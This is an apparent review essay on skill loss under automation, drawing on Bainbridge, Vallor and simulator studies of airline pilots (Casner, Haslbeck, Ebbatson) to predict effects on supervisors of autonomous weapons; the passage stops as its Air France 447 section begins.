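# Skill loss and new skills under automation: evidence from aviation and medicine, and what it predicts for weapon supervisors

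## The question and how skill loss is measured

Skill loss under automation is a decline in people's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. Sociologists of work call it deskilling, a concept that goes back to Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, which described how managers and machines broke up the old factory trades. The concept later fell out of academic use. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor attributes this largely to computers, which seemed to create as much skill as they destroyed. Artificial intelligence has revived the worry because software now makes some of the judgments in jobs such as reading medical scans.

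Much of the worry about skill loss concerns supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. The question is whether someone who moves from doing a task to supervising a machine loses the skill, keeps it or gains another. This matters most when the supervisor's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because that usually takes some of the skill the machine has replaced. Weapon supervisors have this kind of job. They oversee a weapon system that can select or engage targets by itself, and they can approve, stop or override its actions. There is little direct evidence on weapon supervisors, so predictions about them have to rely on the much fuller evidence on pilots and doctors, which comes from simulators, patient files and trials in which researchers took the automated aid away.

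### Terms

Losing a skill is only one of the things that can happen. The distinctions below matter because the remedies differ.

- Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, because a machine now does the task. A captain who landed by hand for years leaves landings to the autopilot for ten more, and then lands badly without it.
- Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the machine does the work through which a person would have learned it. A trainee who has only read scans with software marking the tumours cannot find them on an unmarked scan.
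- Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit or judgment from a machine's errors. Software keeps flagging a harmless kind of mole as cancer, and the dermatologist starts to do the same with the software off.
- Reskilling is gaining a different skill that the automated job demands. A pilot learns to program the flight computer and to predict what it will do next.
- Upskilling is getting better at the original task through use of the machine. A doctor whose software keeps pointing out flat growths in the bowel begins to spot them first.

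The first three terms are now common in medical education. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, list them among the risks of handing clinical reasoning to AI. Writers use the other two more loosely. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, uses "upskilled" for a teacher who has added the critical use of AI to existing skills, which is closer to reskilling as defined here.

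A doctor who has forgotten how to recognise a rare disease (deskilling) and a doctor who never learned to (never-skilling) can fail the same test. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, suggests telling them apart by how quickly they improve after a few fresh cases. People relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so the first doctor should improve quickly and the second should not. Greengrass points out that never-skilling can also happen after training. Even a senior clinician may never learn to recognise an unfamiliar disease if the software supplies the answer straight away.

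### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that supervision undermines the supervisor comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone who can.

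Taking over requires control skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes what happens when operators move a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching an automated process may have become inexperienced again. He then also has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own poor corrections. And since he takes over only when something has gone wrong, he needs more skill than usual.

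The operator also has to work out what is wrong, and Bainbridge gives two reasons why automation makes this harder. First, people retrieve knowledge readily when they use it often, and they come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Second, an operator who has to step in after hours of passive watching has no feel for what the process is doing, and must act before there is time to get one. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

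Bainbridge argues that operators cannot be relied on to watch an automated system and call for help, citing vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Alarms also don't help the operator check the computer's decisions. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

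She also argues that the risk differs between generations of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, and the plant still relies on the skill they gained then. Their successors will never have had that skill. The first generation risks deskilling and the second risks never-skilling, as those terms are defined above.

Skill loss is not inevitable. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice during normal work. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest spending on training. She suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use simulators if that isn't possible, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She thinks failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response rather than better training.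 If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, then in her view no one should build the plant.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's findings and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. Its description still holds. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment that looked at case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. But measuring the size of the skill loss requires tests of people at work, and the loss may well differ from one skill to the next.

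### Kinds of skill

Landing an aircraft or diagnosing a patient requires several abilities, and a machine rarely takes over all of them at once. Five of these abilities come up repeatedly in the evidence.

Hand-eye control is the ability to steer an aircraft, an endoscope or a surgical instrument smoothly. Perceptual recognition is seeing that a patch of tissue or a spot on a scan is abnormal. Tracking and diagnosis means keeping track of what is happening and what comes next, and working out the cause when something goes wrong. Managing the automation includes setting it up correctly, knowing which mode it is in, and judging when to switch it off. Moral judgment is the ability to perceive what is right in a particular situation, such as whether a soldier may attack a person in view.

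These may fade at different rates. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on skill decay in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* and concluded that mentally demanding skills suffer more from disuse than mainly physical ones. They predicted that AI assistants will erode skill more than autopilots have, because an assistant takes over recognition and reasoning as well as control. At the time, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

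The same machine can therefore deskill a person in one task and reskill them in another. A pilot may get worse at flying by hand while getting better at managing the computer that flies the plane. Whether the pilot is better off overall depends on which ability the next emergency requires.

### Vallor's moral deskilling hypothesis

Vallor applies the argument to moral judgment. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills, by practicing repeatedly under the guidance of someone who already has them. A person becomes honest by telling the truth many times, and in doing so learns whom to tell, when and how. Vallor calls this practical knowledge moral skill. A person who has it may still fail to do what they know is right, but without it even someone who sincerely wants to act well will often get it wrong.

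Soldiers have traditionally practised moral skill, the ability to perceive and judge what is right in a situation, by deciding whom to target, when, and with how much force. If weapons took over those decisions, soldiers would lose that practice and, with it, the skill. This loss is called moral deskilling. Vallor grants for the sake of argument that the machines might decide better than soldiers do and kill fewer civilians. She still thinks soldiers would lose something, because their standing as professionals bound by honour and restraint depends on having this skill themselves.

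Vallor doubts that keeping a human "on the loop", the usual reassurance about autonomous weapons, preserves moral skill. In this arrangement, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can veto. Some systems already in service when she wrote gave the operator a fraction of a second to veto. One operator may have to oversee dozens or hundreds of drones. Operators are also more likely to agree with the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to do nothing when it gives no warning, despite other evidence. Vallor therefore expects approving and vetoing to exercise a much narrower set of skills than deciding does.

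Her deeper objection is that a supervisor's authority comes from being fit to overrule a decision, which requires having become good at making decisions of that kind. People develop that skill by having chances to make mistakes and be corrected by those who are already good at it. Once machines make the decisions, no one can learn this way, and the weapon supervisor is in the same position as Bainbridge's second generation of plant operators.

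Vallor doubts that training could fill the gap. In 2013 she called it "highly questionable" whether simulators could carry enough moral weight. She went further in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), writing that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in the practical context of war. Hovd quotes and disputes that passage in *Tools of war and virtue* (2023).

She thinks moral upskilling is also possible. Software could show soldiers morally relevant features of the battlefield that they would otherwise miss, or give them feedback on how well their pattern of decisions fits the standards of their profession. She also proposes that armed forces use automation only in situations where human judgment is consistently and gravely bad, and leave other decisions to soldiers.

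Vallor presents this as a risk. She calls whether a given technology causes deskilling "an empirical question" and offers no data on soldiers. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is firmer and treats moral deskilling as a tangible threat, also on the ground that soldiers acquire military virtues through repetition on the job. The hypothesis is hard to test because a weapon supervisor who approves a strike after real thought presses the same button as one who approves it out of habit. A plant operator's loss of skill, by contrast, shows up as swings in the plant's output.

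### What each kind of study can show

Researchers studying how automation affects skill have to separate assisted performance, which is how well the person and the aid do together, from unassisted performance, which is how well the person does with the aid switched off. The two can move in opposite directions, and unassisted performance is the direct test of deskilling.

An invented example shows how. Take 100 scans, each with one tumour. A radiologist working alone finds 80 of the tumours. The hospital then buys software that marks 90. Suppose the radiologist accepts every correct mark and finds 80% of the tumours the software misses, which is 8 out of 10. Together they find 98. Over the next two years the radiologist's skill declines, and alone she would now find only 60. With the software on, she finds 6 of the 10 it misses, and the total is 96.

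The radiologist has lost a quarter of her skill. When the software is down, she misses 40 tumours in a hundred, where she used to miss 20. The hospital's figures still look excellent because they count what she and the software find together. Detection rose from 80 in a hundred before the software to 98 when it arrived, and has since fallen only to 96. But that small fall means the number of tumours missed by both her and the software has doubled, from two to four.

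In general, if the software finds a share s of the tumours and the person alone finds a share u, the two together find s + (1 − s)u. A fall in u therefore shows up in the joint result only after multiplication by (1 − s). With software that finds 99%, the same 20-point loss of skill would lower the joint score by a fifth of a point, which no hospital would notice. The better the aid, the better it hides the loss. (The sum leaves out false alarms, and real people do not accept every correct mark.)

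On these numbers, patients do better with the software unless it is out of action more than 44% of the time, so the example does not show that buying it was a mistake. Deskilling is a serious problem when the person's main purpose is to cover the machine's failures, which is usually why people put a supervisor over a weapon.

Many trials compare assisted with unassisted work, often by randomly assigning patients or images to be examined with or without the aid. These trials are good evidence of how the aid affects current results, but they cannot show how months of use affect the user's own skill. A large benefit from the aid is compatible with deskilling, upskilling or no change.

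Researchers can test for skill loss by measuring unassisted performance before people start using an aid and again after they have used it for a while. This comparison is direct, but much else may change between the two measurements. Patients may be healthier, workloads may be heavier, or staff may keep the aid for harder cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that grades claims about medical AI by the strength of the studies behind them, therefore treats before-and-after comparisons as a "signal" that needs further testing. Measuring a second group that worked without the aid over the same months would remove much of the doubt.

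A stronger design is to assign people at random to practise with or without the aid, then take it away and test everyone. Macnamara and colleagues describe a thought experiment of this kind, in which the group with the aid would improve faster during practice but might then do worse than the other group once it is gone. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute a difference at the end to anything but the aid. But such experiments tend to be short and often use students or beginners, so they bear more on never-skilling than on the slow decline of an expert. A drop in performance straight after removal may also come partly from the disruption of working in an unfamiliar way. Repeating the test some days later would help to separate disruption from lost skill.

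When researchers cannot assign practice, they compare people who have had different amounts of it, such as pilots who often fly by hand and pilots who rarely do. This is the practical way to study effects that build up over a career. Its weakness is self-selection, because pilots who are already good at flying by hand may choose to do more of it, so the difference in skill could have caused the difference in practice.

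Surveys are the cheapest way to measure skill loss, but they provide the weakest evidence of it. Macnamara and colleagues explain why experts may not notice their own decline. A surgeon who has stopped operating knows she is out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant keeps seeing good results and has no reason to wonder how much she contributed to them. Researchers can still use surveys to find out how often people work without the aid, which they need to know before they attribute any skill loss to it.

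## Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots tested without their automation

Flying on instruments draws on several of the abilities listed above, and people forget them at different speeds. Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer found this in an experiment they first reported in 1960 and published in the journal *Human Factors* in 1971. The experiment involved no automation, but later researchers used it to predict how automation would affect pilots.

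*Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), describes the experiment in detail. The subjects were 26 male undergraduates at the University of Illinois, not working pilots. After four hours in a classroom, they flew the same mission in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator, for 50 minutes a day over five or ten days. After a four-month break, they flew it again. The researchers measured control by how far each student strayed from the right altitude, airspeed, bank and heading, and marked procedural steps as right or wrong.

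After the break, performance declined more on procedures than on aircraft control. The error rate on procedures rose by 16.5 percentage points in the group that had trained for ten days and by 20.1 points in the five-day group. In aircraft control, the ten-day group got significantly worse only at holding airspeed, while the five-day group also got worse at holding altitude and bank. Both groups needed two to four sessions to regain their earlier level of control.

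Later work mostly agrees. Gawron's review of skill retention in *The Doing* (2019) includes a simulated space flight in which control declined only moderately in the first three months without practice, but procedures had declined sharply after one month. There are exceptions, such as people Gawron cites who learned an 83-step industrial painting process and showed no significant loss after 70 days. Gardlin and Sitterley doubt that control and procedures are two different kinds of skill. They think the main difference is organisation, because the parts of a tracking task are usually more closely connected in space and time than the steps of a procedure. If so, a well-organised procedure might be retained as well as hand control.

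In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how well airline pilots retain their skills. They divided instrument flying into hand-eye skills, which are scanning the instruments and moving the controls, and cognitive skills, which include keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering which steps remain and recognising that something is wrong. Airline pilots don't stop flying for four months, but they can lose practice when automation does the flying. They can stay in practice by switching it off now and then, or by following what it does closely enough to do the thinking themselves.

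The researchers therefore predicted that pilots who had once learned hand-eye skills well would keep them even if they rarely practised. They expected cognitive skills to last only in pilots who kept following what the computers were doing.

### How the test worked

The researchers recruited 16 volunteers, seven captains and nine first officers, who were flying the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 hours of flying time, including 623 in the past year. Each flew for about five hours, with a lunch break, in a high-fidelity simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated airport was Memphis, which most of them had never flown to. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and carried out routine tasks on request, but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

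To test hand-eye skills, the researchers took automation away in stages. In the first condition, the autopilot flew the aircraft and the autothrottle managed its speed. In the second, pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows how to steer, and still had the autothrottle. In the third, called raw data flying, pilots had neither the autopilot nor the flight director and worked out what to do from the basic instruments. In all three, they followed a route already programmed into the flight management computer.

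In a separate test, the pilots flew without the flight management computer, which calculates the route, tracks the aircraft along it and moves on to each new leg automatically. They had to navigate by VOR, a system of radio beacons that pilots tune and follow one after another. A pilot can program the whole route into the computer before departure, but when navigating by VOR has to keep track of the aircraft's position and set up each next step during the flight.

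The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns the crew of failures, then made instruments fail on three occasions. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for other thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, and 3 for anything unrelated.

### Hand control

All 16 pilots reported considerable early training in raw data flying. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two said they did so with the flight director off as well.

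The pilots still flew fairly well. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went fully off the scale of the course indicator. On the final approach with raw data, pilots made errors on three of 48 speed assignments and on no altitude assignments. One pilot strayed off the course to the runway and two off the correct descent path, but they noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

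Pilots had more trouble during the arrival, the earlier phase in which the aircraft descends towards the airport. They missed 8% of speed assignments with the autopilot on, 23% when they steered by the flight director and 15% on raw data, though these differences were not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off. That would be a problem of mode awareness (knowing which mode an automated system is in and what it will do next) rather than hand control.

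The largest difference came in the missed approach, the busy climb away from the runway after a pilot abandons a landing, but the paper's text and table report it in opposite directions. According to the text, speed errors were significantly more likely with the flight director than on raw data, with an odds ratio of 9.0, but in the table pilots missed two of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and 12 of 32 on raw data. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a Flight Safety Foundation article, reproduces both versions without comment.

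The text has probably swapped the two conditions. The odds ratio doesn't help check this, because 12/20 divided by 2/30 is 9.0 whichever condition the larger number belongs to. But every other measure in the missed approach was worse on raw data, as were the errors on the final approach. Casner and colleagues also want pilots to practise more on raw data and think that steering by the flight director probably does not keep instrument scanning sharp, which again suggests a swap.

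If the table is right, the paper's description of these skills as "largely intact" is a little generous. Hand control held up well in calm conditions but less well under pressure. In the most demanding phase, pilots flying on raw data missed more than a third of their speed assignments by a margin the researchers had defined as operationally significant.

### Navigation

All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in VOR navigation, but none still practised it. Fifteen could still tune a beacon and set a course to it, and 15 reached it.

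The pilots had trouble keeping up with the flight. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. The average altitude error was 4,686 feet, compared with 732 feet in the raw data arrival. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Six then flew the wrong heading away from the airport. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors.

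The error rates for the "intact" and "faded" skills are closer than those words suggest. The published counts show 34 errors in 336 assignments on raw data, or about 10%, and 27 in 160 on the navigation tasks, or about 17%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring differ. The kind of error is stronger evidence for the contrast. A pilot who drifts off the descent path sees a needle move and can go around, as these pilots did, but he may have nothing to alert him when he loses track of the next step.

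These results also differ a little from the earlier experiment with students, in which Mengelkoch and his colleagues found that people forget procedural steps. The airline pilots remembered the steps for working the radio equipment but did not keep checking where they were and what came next. Both are cognitive skills, but a refresher course on procedures would help only with remembering the steps.

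### Instrument failures

In the first two failures, the pilot's own altimeter lagged or his heading indicator gave a false reading, but the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators worked normally, so a glance at them would have revealed the fault. In the third, the researchers simulated a blockage in the air-pressure system that feeds the airspeed indicators, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Ice caused the same kind of failure before Air France 447 crashed in 2009.

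| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
| False heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 reached the stall warning | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but their responses varied much more. With the bad altimeter, all five pilots who did not cross-check their instruments went off their altitude. So did seven of the 11 who did cross-check, so those seven either checked too late or could not tell which instrument to trust.

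When the airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed it until the stick shaker went off. This device rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall, when the wings no longer produce enough lift. The usual response is to lower the nose and add thrust. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between four and 13.

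It is less clear that these pilots had lost a skill. Seven of them said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, and they did no better than the rest on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines have pilots practise only a few familiar failures. Stephen Casner went further in an interview for Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), saying of pilot training, "We're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting." If that is right, at least part of the weakness is never-skilling, and more frequent practice of the existing kind would not fix that part.

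The failures also tested more than skill, because pilots did not know that the warnings were off, whereas in the navigation test they knew that the computer was off. Some may have been slow to distrust an instrument because the warning system was silent. That would be automation bias, which could affect even a pilot with good diagnostic skills.

### Wandering thoughts

Pilots' minds wandered more when the automation did more. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 20% of answers with the autopilot on, 12% when they steered by the flight director and 7% when they flew on raw data. The share was 20% when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when pilots navigated themselves.

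The pilots whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors than the others, but no more errors in hand flying. The correlation between a pilot's share of unrelated thoughts and his number of navigation errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squared, this means that differences in unrelated thoughts account for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. For the false airspeed failure, unrelated thoughts over the whole session had a correlation of 0.76 with the number of stall warnings, and so account for nearly 60% of the variation in warnings.

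Casner and colleagues think this reflects how pilots use the time that automation frees. Pilots who keep following the flight in their heads keep practising, while the skills of those who leave it to the computer fade. If they're right, a supervisor can stay in practice without touching the controls, as long as he keeps thinking through the task. That would help supervisory control in general, because asking people to pay attention is much easier than giving them back the work.

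The correlations do not show that attention preserves skill, for several reasons:

- Cause could run the other way. A pilot who can no longer follow the navigation easily may find less in it to think about.
- Something else could produce both. A pilot who was tired that day, or who did not take the exercise seriously, might daydream more and also make more mistakes.
- The theory is about habits built up over years, but the researchers sampled thoughts on a single day.
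- With 16 pilots, both figures are imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.83 for the first correlation and 0.42 to 0.91 for the second. The paper gives a correlation for only one of the three failures.

Daydreaming at the wrong moment, without any loss of skill, seems unlikely to explain the navigation errors, because only 5% of pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight while they were navigating for themselves. To test properly whether actively following the computer's work preserves skill, researchers would have to assign some pilots to do this for months, leave others to their usual habits, and then switch the computer off for both groups.

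A companion study looked more closely at when pilots' minds wander. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, asked 18 747-400 pilots to fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport, crossing two points at assigned altitudes. Pilots chose how much of the descent to hand over. At the higher level of automation, the computer planned the descent and decided when to begin it. At the lower level, the pilot did that and then entered each altitude and speed for the aircraft to follow. The researchers asked each pilot about his thoughts eight times, which gave 144 answers. (Werfelman writes that the two studies used the same simulator sessions, but the numbers of pilots, their average experience and the airports all differ.)

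More automation freed pilots to think ahead. Thoughts about the task at hand fell from 50% at the lower level of automation to 27% at the higher one, while broader thoughts about the flight rose from 29% to 56%. Thoughts unrelated to the flight hardly changed, at 21% and 18%. These unrelated thoughts made up 21% of the total when pilots were on course to meet their altitude and speed targets, but 7% when they were about to miss one. They made up 2% while pilots were entering something into the automation and 25% when their hands were off it.

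The higher level of automation made no difference here, probably because the automation was steering the aircraft at both levels. Switching off the autopilot did make a difference in the study of 16 pilots. The two studies' findings on mind wandering and performance may both be true, though they seem to conflict, because *Thoughts in Flight* compares moments while the correlations in the other study compare people. A pilot's mind wanders when the flight is going well, which is a sensible time for it, but the pilots whose minds wander most may still be the ones who struggle when the automation is gone.

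Only 24 of the 144 answers in *Thoughts in Flight* came from the lower level of automation, because pilots mostly chose the higher one, so the comparison between levels is rough. The paper acknowledges other limits: it did not measure how well pilots understood their situation, pilots may not have admitted to every stray thought, and it studied a single task, only in a simulator, at two fairly high levels of automation. It predicts more daydreaming on real long-haul flights, which are longer and duller than a demanding arrival under observation.

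They also doubt that making automation more reliable would fix the problem, since pilots' minds wander most when the automation is working. They would rather give pilots something to do, such as following set procedures for monitoring or doing tasks that the automation returns to them from time to time. In an earlier experiment by Casner, even perfunctory conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going restored their awareness of both.

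Telling people to concentrate may not work. In a follow-up study of a practical monitoring task, *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) found that diligence, distraction and daydreaming all led to lapses. Schooler explained in a summary by UC Santa Barbara (2015) that long uninterrupted watching drains people, but the interruptions that relieve it also cause lapses. This fits the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge relied on three decades earlier. Even if attentive supervision does preserve cognitive skills, most supervisors may not be able to sustain it for long.

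### How far the result goes

Sixteen pilots is a small sample, but John Hansman, an aviation researcher at MIT who was not involved in the study, told Inside Science that the number was reasonable because high-fidelity simulator studies are so expensive. The sample is large enough to show that navigation errors were common, since 15 of the 16 pilots made at least one. It is much less useful for showing that a skill is safe, because even if all 16 pilots perform a task perfectly, the true failure rate among such pilots could be as high as one in six. The pilots were also volunteers, who may have been more confident than their colleagues, in which case the average airline pilot would do worse.

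A more serious weakness is that the study cannot measure a loss of skill. The researchers tested the pilots without automation once and had no record of how well they navigated by VOR when they were new. They also had no comparison group of similar pilots who had spent the same years without automation. The evidence that these pilots used to be better is their own report of thorough early training. It is plausible that they were better at navigation, because pilots once had to navigate this way every day, but doubtful that they were better at handling instrument failures, because three of the 16 did not report considerable early practice. The researchers also did not repeat the test some days later, so some of the navigation errors may come from disruption rather than lost skill.

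The pilots whose hand control held up so well belong to Bainbridge's first generation, who learned to do the job before a machine did it. They had spent 27% of their flying time in aircraft without a flight management computer, or about 4,800 hours for a pilot with average experience. Casner and colleagues stress that their findings assume this early mastery and may not hold if airlines cut back basic flying in training. A pilot who has used automation from the start may never have developed the hand control that these pilots kept.

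The study also leaves open whether practice matters. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying errors on the arrival or the approach, but only two of their pilots ever practised on raw data, so they could hardly have found one. To answer the question, researchers need pilots who differ widely in how much they practise. Ebbatson and colleagues took this approach in 2010, as did Haslbeck and Hoermann in 2016.

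## Recent practice and the decline of manual flying

How much airline pilots fly by hand depends largely on their routes. At one European airline, short-haul pilots made about 16 landings a month, while long-haul pilots, who cruised for hours on autopilot between landings, made two or three. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used this difference to test whether recent practice affects how precisely pilots fly by hand.

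### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

The airline's rostering department picked 126 pilots at random, which avoids the problem of unusually confident volunteers. They came from the short-haul Airbus A320 fleet and the long-haul A340 fleet. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a later analysis of the same pilots, reported these averages:

| Group | Pilots | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
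|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in a full-motion simulator, with gusty wind, light rain and cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, so the pilots had to finish on raw data, following the instrument landing system's radio beams. One beam marks the line to the runway (the localizer) and the other marks the descent path (the glide slope). The researchers measured how far the pilots strayed from each beam.

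The design helps separate recent practice from time since training. The short-haul captains had left flight school about six years before the long-haul first officers, but they landed seven times as often. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots strayed further. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than years since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the aircraft type. Self-selection is also less of a worry than in most such comparisons, because how often a pilot lands depends largely on the roster.

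An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), shows how large the difference can be. It compared the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, who were probably among the 126. It measured deviations in dots, the marks on the pilot's display. Licensing rules allow at most one dot.

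| Measure | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation to the left | 0.25 dots | 0.14 dots | 0.39 |
| Largest deviation to the right | 0.65 dots | 0.30 dots | 0.36 |
| Largest deviation above the glide slope | 0.80 dots | 0.48 dots | 0.27 |
| Largest deviation below the glide slope | 0.47 dots | 0.27 dots | 0.38 |
| Overall error, localizer | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.73 |
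| Overall error, glide slope | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| Pilots who broke the one-dot limit | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 | not given |

Overall error here is the root mean square error, which averages deviations over the whole approach and gives large ones extra weight. These values look too small to be in dots, so the ratios are more useful than the values. The captains' overall error was about two and a half times that of the first officers. The effect size of 0.73, when squared, means that a pilot's group accounts for just over half of the variation in the score. That is very large, but comparing the two extremes exaggerates the effect, and the difference across a whole airline would be smaller.

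The main weakness of both papers is that every long-haul pilot flew an A340 simulator and every short-haul pilot an A320. The A340 weighs more than four times as much, but Haslbeck and colleagues argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike and that the heavier aircraft's inertia may even help in gusts. Their argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out an effect of aircraft type. Testing the same pilots before and after they moved between fleets would better separate the effects of practice from those of aircraft type.

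Differences in age and recent training also weaken the comparison of extremes. The captains were 20 years older on average, and their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying in theirs. However, the study of all 126 pilots found only minor effects of age and rank.

Some of the lost precision may also be a choice. *Stirring the Pot* distinguishes pilots who keep correcting small deviations from pilots who accept a small, steady one to save effort. Long-haul pilots accepted a steady deviation from the localizer in 47% of approach segments, and short-haul pilots in 35%. A pilot who tolerates half a dot may be able to do better if he has to. But the researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible, so choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

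*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Matthew Ebbatson's doctoral thesis and the basis for the 2010 paper, reports tests of airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots flew straight and level, then an approach, then a missed approach, with one engine out and a shifting crosswind. An examiner judged that a significant proportion flew poorly. Performance depended on how much pilots had recently flown by hand, not on their longer-term manual flying experience. The effect appeared in how well they held their airspeed, which many of Casner's 747 pilots also had trouble doing.

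Differences between aircraft might explain the German result, but they cannot explain Ebbatson's. Self-selection could explain Ebbatson's, because pilots partly choose how much they hand-fly. Still, the two results agree, and together they are harder to explain away than either is alone.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that pilots of widebody aircraft, who mostly fly long routes, did about as well in a test of manual flying as pilots of narrowbody aircraft. Thirty US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing, and a check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline licence. The average grades ranged from below 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for take-off. Gillen suggests that the widebody pilots' greater experience in older, less automated aircraft offset the narrowbody pilots' more recent practice.

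Gillen compared only 12 widebody pilots with 18 narrowbody pilots, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference. He probably would have detected one as large as the gap between the extreme groups in Germany, unless the five-point grading scale was too coarse to show it. His result therefore casts more doubt on the size of the fleet effect than on its existence.

### Precision and serious errors

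Casner and colleagues called their pilots' hand control largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that it erodes. Both can be right because Casner's team counted only deviations large enough to matter operationally, while Haslbeck and Hoermann recorded deviations of any size.

The long-haul captains' results show that a skill can decline by one standard and still meet the other. Their greatest deviation above the glide slope averaged 0.80 dots, compared with 0.48 for the first officers, so the average captain flew much less precisely but stayed within the limit. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the limit, compared with two of the 30 first officers, but by Fisher's exact test a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The data are strong evidence that the captains were less precise, but only suggestive evidence that they made serious errors more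 often.

Casner's 16 pilots were far too few to detect a difference in serious errors if 57 are barely enough. "Largely intact" therefore means only that most of them could still fly an acceptable approach, though perhaps not as well as they once did.

Imprecision still matters because it reduces the margin for error. A pilot who strays by 0.3 dots on a normal approach can cope with a strong gust or a moment's distraction, but one who strays by 0.8 may not. The captains also varied much more than the first officers. This matters because passengers' safety depends on the individual pilot, and a group's average can look acceptable even when a quarter of its members would fail a licence check.

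### Air France 447

The accident people cite most often as evidence of lost flying skill is the crash of an Air France Airbus A330 in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

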